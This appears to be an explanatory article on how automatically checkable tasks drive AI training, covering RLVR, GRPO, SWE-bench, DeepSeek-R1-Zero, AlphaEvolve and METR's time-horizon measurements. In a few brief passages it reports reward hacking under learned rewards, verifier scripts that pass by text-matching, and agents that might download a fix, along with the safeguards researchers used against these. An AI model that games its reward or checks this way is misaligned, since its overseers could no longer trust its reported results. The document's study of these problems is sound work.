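# Verifiable objectives in AI training: why checkable tasks improve fastest, and what passing a check does not show

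## What makes a task automatically checkable?

AI systems have improved fastest at tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests or solving mathematics problems with a known answer. A *verifier* is the program or procedure that checks an attempt at the task and returns pass, fail or a score. A goal is a *verifiable objective* if a verifier can judge automatically, repeatedly and at little expense whether it has been met. Sorting a list of names is a verifiable objective, but writing a good obituary is not, because people have to read the result and may disagree about it.

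Verifiers matter because they can be used in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system makes many attempts, each attempt receives a number called the *reward*, and training makes attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. When a verifier supplies the reward, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training language models, introduced the term. It gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else.

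Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The *intent* is what that person wants, including what they did not write down, such as what should happen if the list is empty. A *specification* is an explicit statement of what a correct result must satisfy. Here it could be that, for every non-empty list, the output belongs to the list and no member of the list exceeds it. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the intent, such as a pair of tests requiring that [3, 1, 2] gives 3 and [5] gives 5. A function that returns the first item passes both tests. It is a *false positive*, a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. A *false negative* is a correct solution that the verifier rejects, such as a function named "maximum" when the tests require the name "largest".

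Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, measure a verifier's errors against the reward the designer intended. The false positive rate is the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt, given that the attempt is wrong. The false negative rate is the probability that it rejects an attempt, given that the attempt is correct. They note that the designer must choose what the intended reward is. If the designer cares about valid reasoning, a right answer reached through a bad argument is also a false positive.

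### Five kinds of check

The common checks run, roughly, from those that establish little to those that establish a great deal.

Compilation is the weakest of the automatic checks on code. A compiler translates source code into something a machine can run, and stops with an error if the code breaks the rules of the language. In a strictly typed language, those rules exclude mistakes such as adding a number to a name. But code can compile without doing what it was meant to do. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a function that returns the smallest will still compile.

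Tests go further because they run the code. Each test supplies an input and compares the result with the expected one, so a pass shows that the code behaved correctly on those inputs and on that machine. It doesn't show how the code handles other inputs, or whether it has qualities that nobody wrote a test for. Gupta and Joshi conclude that when a test suite gives the wrong verdict, it has usually accepted a wrong program.

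In mathematics, the usual check compares the final answer with a stored key. A match does not show that the reasoning holds, that the solver did not guess, or that the key is right. The comparison can also go wrong, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "1/2" and "0.5". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used rule-based checkers fail to recognise equivalent answers in other formats. According to figures in Gupta and Joshi's survey, at least 99% of the answers that such checkers accept on mathematics problems are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average.

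To find the cause, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning and ran the rewrites through four common checkers. The checkers' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one widely used library in its default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures; a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. One checker also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. Models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages describe the checkers, not any model's true score.

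Some tasks have no single right answer but can be scored, and the check is whether the score improves. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A better score shows only that the new candidate beats the old one on that measure, not that it is the best possible or that the measure captures what people care about. In the hexagon problem the measure matches the goal, but a program's running time on a handful of sample inputs may not reflect its speed in normal use.

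A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof, and a core program called the kernel checks every step. An accepted proof shows that the theorem follows from the axioms in every case it covers. A proof that the function above meets its specification would hold for all non-empty lists, including those no tester would think to try.

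The remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, distinguishes this question of faithfulness from whether the statement is derivable and whether the checking software is sound. The kernel checks only derivability. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists ways in which faithfulness fails, such as dropping a hypothesis or using natural numbers where the original problem had integers. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write down some complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis.

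Human readers still have to inspect the statement being proved, but this can take little reading. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) presents a Lean proof of a hard result about Fourier series. Apart from the standard library, a reader must audit only 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project. Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about the physical machine that runs it. *What the Proofs Assume*, by the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, notes that no proof gives absolute guarantees about the physical world and cites cosmic rays as an example.

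### Easier to check than to find

A task has *asymmetry of verification* when its solutions are much easier to check than to find. The AI researcher Jason Wei popularized the phrase in a July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, with examples that differ widely in asymmetry. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against interlocking constraints, while checking a filled grid means reading nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Adding two 900-digit numbers has almost no asymmetry, because the obvious way to check the sum is to do it again. Checking an essay full of factual claims can take longer than writing it, because every claim has to be traced to a source.

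Anyone can check a sudoku solution from the puzzle alone, because the grid contains the constraints. Checking a proposed answer of 204 to a competition mathematics problem is instant only with an answer key. Without the key, Kim observes in *Rethinking Verifiability*, verifying the answer is almost as hard as solving the problem.

The most striking recent case of asymmetry needed no key. The Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, concerns maps that take *n* complex numbers to *n* complex numbers by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map, computed from its partial derivatives, is a non-zero constant exactly when the map is invertible in a small neighbourhood of every point. Keller's conjecture was that such a map is then invertible as a whole. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company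 Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions in what Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes as a tiny social media post. Anthropic's model Claude Fable had done work leading to the map, which takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by hand. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the first output coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Similar arithmetic shows that the other two are zero.

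In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the check "an extremely quick verification" and thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map. For a map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, while a general degree-seven polynomial in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the map in the proof assistant Isabelle on the day of the announcement.

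The result was easy to check as much because it was a counterexample as because of the problem itself. If the conjecture had been true, no short calculation could have shown it, and mathematicians would have had to read or formalise a long proof. The calculation also did not show why the map works. Tao's post gives a geometric explanation, which took far more effort to set out than the check did. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

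### Wei's rule and Karpathy's conditions

Wei derives his "verifier's law" from this asymmetry. It holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His main evidence in the post is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and have so far been solved. A later version, renamed "verifier's rule", distinguishes the rule from the question of whether P = NP. The rule sets no limit on how much computation a solution will take, and it extends to physical tasks, such as finding a better catalyst, provided that someone builds a way to measure results quickly and at scale.

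Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, reached a similar view in his November 2025 post *Verifiability*. He argued that earlier computing automated what people could specify as explicit steps, whereas AI training automates what people can verify. In his view, the test is whether a system can practise the task, and he names three conditions for the practice environment. The table compares them with the five properties in Wei's rule.

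| Wei's property | Nearest condition in Karpathy |
|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | None |
| Fast to verify: a few seconds for each solution | Efficient: the system can make many attempts |
| Scalable to verify: many solutions at the same time | Efficient |
| Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely | None |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked by how good they are | Rewardable: an automated process rewards any given attempt |
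| None | Resettable: the system can start a new attempt |

Karpathy adds the condition that a task can be reset because he considers activities as well as answers. Wei doesn't need to mention resetting, since a wrong answer such as an incorrect sudoku grid can simply be discarded. A negotiation with a real customer can't be restarted from the same point, because the customer remembers the last attempt. Training on such a task requires a simulation that can return to its starting state, and that simulation is another proxy for the real task.

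Wei requires the verdict to be good, while Karpathy requires only that it be automatic. The two tests that accepted "return the first item" would satisfy Karpathy's list because anyone can rerun them, they take no time, and they yield a reward. Only Wei's requirement of low noise counts against them. "Noise" suggests random errors, but a verifier can also make the same mistake every time, and a model can learn to exploit that. Wei's requirement of a continuous reward is less strict than it appears, since he concedes that most benchmarks mark each solution right or wrong and that averaging over many problems still gives a graded score.

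### How preparation makes a task checkable

Few tasks start with all these properties, but Wei points out that people can add them by doing work in advance. Somebody solves the competition problem once and writes down the answer key, or writes a test suite with ample coverage, and each check after that takes almost no work. Kim calls such material privileged information because the trainer has it but the model does not have it at the time of use. An answer key exists only for a problem that somebody has already solved, so training against keys is practice on old problems in the hope of doing well on new ones. The hexagon puzzle, by contrast, allows a direct search for an answer nobody has.

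SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, shows this preparation on a large scale. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that developers had accepted and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded any case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

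The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests. To grade its answer, the evaluation software restores the old code, adds the developers' tests, applies the model's change (the "patch") and runs the tests. Two groups count:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
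- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after. They check that the patch has not broken something else.

The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that does not apply scores zero. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so often only one test checks that the reported problem is gone. Even so, the models of 2023 did poorly under this grading. About 43% of the patches from Anthropic's Claude 2 applied to the code, but the model resolved only about 2% of the issues.

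The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests reject some correct fixes written by others, which are false negatives. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as a cleaner set, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of those 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found that 35.5% of the 138 still had tests that required particular implementation details. In one task, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue. A patch that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails with an import error before any test runs.

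## How does an automatic check make a model more capable?

The tests that grade a SWE-bench patch show whether it passes, but they don't change the model that wrote it. A developer can make the model more capable by training it on such results, so that it becomes more likely to write attempts that pass. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use the results to pick its best attempt, or to guide a search that improves an attempt over many rounds.

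### One round of training

RLVR repeats a short cycle of attempts, grades and adjustments. One widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm with which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. The cycle, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, runs roughly like this:

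1. The current model attempts the same problem several times. It picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier grades each attempt, usually with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program works out each attempt's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
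4. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.
5. The adjusted model attempts the next problems.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The two upward adjustments balance the six downward ones. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65. If seven had passed, each would have received +0.38, and the single failure −2.65. Attempts with the rarer outcome in a group therefore get larger adjustments.

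Comparing attempts with each other also saves computing power. Older methods usually train a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's preprint on the same model, explains that GRPO uses the group's average reward as its estimate instead.

The verifier scores only the finished attempt, so every token in it receives the same advantage. A mistake that the model later corrected is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many attempts, the steps that tend to lead to a pass become more likely relative to the others, but a single group of attempts gives little information about which steps those are.

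The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, averages this expression over problems and attempts:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here A is the advantage. The ratio ρ is the attempt's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it, so it starts at 1. Increasing the expression means raising ρ when A is positive and lowering it when A is negative. The clip function caps ρ at two limits, so moving ρ past them does not increase the expression further. This stops one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), a study of how to combine specialised models, sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.28.

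The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, which is at first the starting model. D estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each attempt it equals x − log x − 1, where x is the attempt's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. This is zero when both models give the attempt the same probability and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how heavily drift is penalized. The penalty makes training less likely to damage what the model already does well in order to gain a few more passes.

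DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore restrained how far the model moved within each stretch of training, but set no fixed limit over the whole run. Some later training drops the penalty. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, uses an objective with the clipped term but no drift penalty.

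### Matching difficulty to ability

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. Such a group takes as much computing time as any other, but the model learns nothing from its grades.

How often this happens depends on the chance p that a single attempt passes. A group of eight contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸:

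| Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

At a 1% solve rate, about 92% of groups contain no pass. Larger groups help somewhat. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 15%. Choosing problems the model sometimes solves helps much more.

Du and colleagues measured how few problems meet that condition. They ran a model four times on each of a large pool of software tasks and kept those it solved one, two or three times. In the unscreened pool, the model never solved 72.7% of tasks and always solved 13.4%. Static filters, build checks and this screening cut 36,884 candidate tasks to 2,699. They then trained on four pools of 951 tasks each under otherwise matched settings. Training on tasks from the full one-to-three range brought the average solve rate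 on held-out tasks to 67.1%, while training on a random sample of unscreened tasks produced no net improvement.

A well-chosen pool also goes stale as the model improves. In the main run with one agent program, OpenHands, the share of groups with no variation rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last, because tasks that the model always solved accumulated faster than hopeless ones disappeared. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of harder problems, and a starting model that already succeeds now and then. (Whether training then adds abilities or makes existing ones more dependable is a separate dispute.)

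### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025. Developers usually began by training a model on worked examples of good reasoning, but DeepSeek skipped that step and applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would try.

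The reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or ran code against tests. For format, the model had to put its reasoning between set markers. The reward did not assess the quality of the reasoning. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems.

The researchers tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, reports that the model's average score for a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The version published in Nature in September 2025 gives the same starting score but a final score of 77.9%, which Guo and colleagues note is well above the average human competitor's. Both versions report 86.7% when the researchers sampled many answers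 to each problem and took the most common.

The model's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked earlier steps and switched to another approach, though no one had written these behaviors into the reward. Longer responses were part of the improvement. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, the researchers doubled the maximum response length, and performance and response length both jumped.

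R1-Zero improved much less at things its verifier did not grade. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a rival's. DeepSeek then built R1 from the same base model with further stages, including training on examples and on rewards for helpfulness. R1 scored 87.6% on the same test. The extra stages made little difference on AIME, where R1 scored 79.8%.

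Scores on one competition don't show how widely the method works, but other developers adopted it quickly. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" in that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

### Computing power in place of human labels

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, which makes about 5.3 million graded attempts. At one minute per attempt, a person would have needed about 44 years of full-time work to grade them. A program graded them instead, and it gave the same answer the same grade every time.

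People still had to write the problems and the answer keys, but the training program used each key about 26 times on average (16 attempts per problem, with 1.6 passes through the problem set). To get more practice from the same problems, a developer only has to pay for more computing. Training by imitation, by contrast, needs a new worked solution for each new example, and Guo and colleagues argue that human examples also cap the performance of a model that copies them. Karpathy lists imitation among the "weaker means" left for tasks that no program can check.

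For qualities such as helpfulness, developers have mostly used rewards learned from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. This method can be used for tasks with no answer key, though Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that such preferences are subjective.

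The learned reward is also easier to exploit. It is a statistical guess about what people like, so a model in training can find answers that score well but aren't good. DeepSeek used both kinds of reward for R1 but trusted the learned one less. To train the reward model for helpfulness, it collected 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by another language model instead of people. It then used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits a difference between what the reward measures and what its designers intended. By contrast, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a rule-based reward for 10,400 steps.

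### Checkable tasks in bulk

Practice on this scale needs many problems with verifiers. Public code repositories contain plenty of pull requests, like those behind SWE-bench, that can be turned into such problems. The hard part is getting an old version of each project to run, because each needs its own libraries and tools. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) supplied 2,438 such training tasks from 11 Python repositories.

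To remove that bottleneck, *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to do the preparation. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University, started with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They discarded those that were too large or had no tests, favoured those linked to a reported issue, and kept about a million.

For each pull request, a language model separates the developers' change into the fix and the tests. The agent receives the old code with the new tests added. It installs whatever the project needs and writes a short verifier script that runs either the developers' tests or new ones. The agent can switch the fix on and off, and the pipeline accepts a script only if it fails without the fix and passes with it. Otherwise, the agent gets the result and tries again, for up to about 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests,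 these retries raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

The pipeline thus tests the checking script itself by running it on two versions of the code, which is easier than judging directly whether an agent has set up a complicated project properly. But a script can pass this test without running any of the code, by searching the source files for a line that appears in the developers' fix. Used as a training reward, such a script would fail every good solution with different wording and pass broken code that happened to contain the right line.

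Chen and colleagues therefore have a language model inspect each script while the agent works and reject any that merely match text. On a test set of 320 pull requests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that separated the two versions in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% also passed the inspection. The team trained a smaller, cheaper model to write the scripts, which reached 78.4%, and used it for the full run.

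The result was 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories, about 350 times as many as in SWE-bench. The most common languages were Python and JavaScript or TypeScript, and the others included Go, Java, Rust and C++. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a similar collection of 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories.

A task can pass the two-version check and still be flawed, because the check only shows how the script handles the unfixed code and the developers' own fix. A model in training will write code that differs from both. Chen and colleagues found ambiguous task descriptions and tests that did not match the descriptions. They built an AI judge to detect these faults, and it agreed with human labels 78.7% of the time.

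Even so, the tasks were good enough to train on, and the researchers used them in two experiments. In the first, a large model attempted the tasks, and another model trained on about 500,000 of the attempts that passed both the verifier and a further quality filter. The second model's score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 31% to over 46% on a version with several programming languages. Part of that gain may come from copying a larger model. The second experiment isolates the verifier's effect better, because it used the pass-or-fail result as the reward in reinforcement learning. A smaller model trained this way went from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on the multilingual test.

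### What training adds in 2026

DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software tasks for R1. Guo and colleagues explain that each attempt took so long to evaluate that it slowed the whole process, and that R1 was therefore not much better than its predecessor at these tasks. By 2026, developers routinely trained models on software tasks. The cycle of attempts, grades and adjustments is much the same as before, but an attempt is now a long session in which the model reads files, runs commands, edits code and reacts to the results.

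Du and colleagues at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on 2,699 screened tasks. They went through the set three times, with eight attempts at each task per pass, for a total of about 65,000 attempts. With OpenHands, an attempt took 15 minutes on average, of which the agent's work took 14 minutes and the verifier 36 seconds. Checking therefore took much less time than the work being checked, as the method requires. But the trainer spent 41% of its time waiting for attempts to finish, even though the system started new ones without waiting for the slowest.

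The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4% with the agent program OpenHands, and by 5.8 and 9.4 percentage points with two others. The training tasks and the benchmark had no repositories in common. The final scores are slightly inflated because they are the highest the researchers measured on this benchmark during training. With OpenHands, the trained model reread a file after editing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6%, and looked at about seven files before its first edit, up from three or four.

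Long sessions in a working computer system introduce grading problems that a mathematics answer key doesn't have. A crashed server can make a good attempt look like a failure, so Du and colleagues excluded attempts that ended in such faults from training (2.4% to 7.1%, depending on the agent program). An agent may also find the developers' fix in the project's history or download it, so the researchers hid the history during each attempt and restricted network access.

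Developers also train on more kinds of task. For *Replay, Don't Resample*, researchers trained separate experts in web-style search, database queries and reasoning, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem in every step, and then combined them in one model. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team's account of its methods, describes additions that bring back judgement, which automatic checks had the great advantage of not needing. An AI judge removes tasks whose tests do not match their instructions, and the team monitors how an agent arrived at its solution as well as whether the solution passed. For work that tests cover badly, such as the look of a web page, the team uses written scoring criteria, users' feedback and AI evaluators.

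### Picking the best of many attempts

A verifier is useful even if nobody trains on its results. If each independent attempt at a problem passes with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is called pass@k. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

With a perfect verifier, this is also the chance of ending up with a correct answer, because the verifier picks out the attempt that passed. Without one, the user has a hundred answers, of which perhaps two are right, and no way to tell which. Taking the most common answer, as DeepSeek did to reach 86.7% on AIME, needs no verifier, but it works only when the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. An answer that appears twice in a hundred attempts will seldom win that vote. (Verifiers that accept some wrong answers complicate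 the calculation, since every extra attempt is another chance to slip one past them.)

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A 2% average over a whole benchmark could mean that the model has a 2% chance on every problem, or that it always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the others. In the second case, a hundred attempts solve no more problems than one. Additional attempts also help less and less. For the model with a 2% chance on every problem, a second hundred attempts take as much compute as the first but only raise the probability of solving a given problem from 87% to 98%.

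### Search guided by a score

Keeping only the best attempt discards anything useful in the others. If the verifier returns a score instead of a pass or fail, a system can start its next attempts from the best ones so far. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) does this with computer programs.

A person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator, which is the verifier. The system puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt that asks Google's Gemini models for changes. It runs the changed programs, and the evaluator scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a form of encryption, explains that only the highest-ranked correct programs return to the database. The ranking also preserves some variety, for instance in program length, so that the search does not settle too soon on one idea.

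The language models' weights stay the same throughout this process, and the improvement accumulates in the database of programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which uses an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve on a problem in combinatorics, contrasts this approach with methods that train a model on the problem at hand.

A search needs far fewer attempts if it keeps each improvement it finds. Suppose a good program needs 15 separate changes and each proposal has a one-in-ten chance of supplying the next one. A search that keeps each change needs about 150 proposals, whereas a single attempt that had to get all 15 right would succeed once in 10¹⁵ tries. This method works only if the score rises at each step, which is why a graded score is much more useful here than a pass or fail at the end.

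AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to an optimisation program, which then found the algorithm. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as the usual way of applying AlphaEvolve to mathematics: the language model, which takes a lot of computation to run, designs a search procedure that can then run many times with little computation.

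Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve, used in Google's data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and another of its programs sped up an important calculation in Gemini by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

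A search does not select for anything its score leaves out. The matrix result, for example, minimised the number of multiplications, not running time. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that needs no complex numbers, only a number system that allows division by two. This version uses 48 multiplications and 204 other operations. The paper counts arithmetic operations but does not measure whether the algorithm runs faster.

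People still choose the problem the search works on. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns ω, the exponent that describes how the work of multiplying two very large matrices grows with their size. With AlphaEvolve's help, researchers designed a better optimiser for a problem other mathematicians had formulated in 2025, and lowered the best upper bound on ω to 2.371177. This improvement is about as large as most others since 1990, but they expect that much larger ones will need new mathematical ideas.

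Within these limits, the method has spread. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports a 30% reduction in one kind of DNA-sequencing error and regular use in designing Google's AI chips. In one case, the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a store of frequently used data, where earlier efforts had taken people months. AlphaEvolve's designers fixed its search procedure in advance, but newer systems let the AI choose the procedure. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an AI agent decides how to conduct the search, and the verifier only scores what it produces.

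## How much of recent AI progress does checkability explain?

Training a model on a verifier's verdicts and searching for high-scoring outputs both require a verifier that can run thousands or millions of times. If that requirement determines how fast AI improves, progress should have been fastest on tasks that can be checked automatically with little computation, and slower on tasks whose results people have to judge. Wei and Karpathy both expect this pattern, and the record since 2024 broadly matches it, but several other explanations predict much the same record.

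### Evidence from mathematics and software

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, each with an answer that a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest tier, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models from one another.

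That is very fast progress on a checkable task. But to attribute it to checkability, we need to know how much AI improved over the same 14 months on tasks of similar difficulty that no program can check, and hardly anyone measured that.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the longest record for software. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, which rates tasks by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, times them, and fits a curve for each model. In simplified form, the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t* is

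P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes task difficulty, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designed them so that a program can evaluate success.

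METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026; updated November 20, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks with clear feedback. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate.

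The acceleration began at about the time developers adopted RLVR, as we would expect if verifiers determined the rate of progress, but developers also changed many other things in those years.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

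*How to game the METR plot* raises the more basic objection that, once METR assumes a curve of this shape, a new model that solves one more long task will almost certainly continue the exponential trend. This is a good reason not to read much into the smoothness of the line, but newer models do complete longer tasks.

Trends like these can only show that fast progress is correlated with easy checking. Training experiments are better evidence that easy checking causes fast progress. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a verifier that graded mathematics but not helpfulness, and it improved far more at mathematics. The base model and training method were the same for both.

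### METR's tests of judgment

The November update also covers tasks without clear feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the designs. In the other, models score philosophical arguments, and METR found that they did this less well than people.

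Accounts of the first task differ. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-written designs useful, but according to another summary, METR called some of them "borderline-useful". Both can be true if "borderline-useful" means not quite useful, and the models did badly on either account. The distinction still matters for spotting a trend, because a count of useful designs would stay at zero even as the designs improved from hopeless to nearly good enough.

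A developer would struggle to train on the first task because a researcher has to read each proposed evaluation, and perhaps build and run it, before knowing whether it measures anything of interest. METR's staff could not do that for the millions of attempts that a training run like R1-Zero's needs.

Earlier METR tests had shown the same unevenness in a single model. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR's September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) included a benchmark of conceptual argument and a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report.

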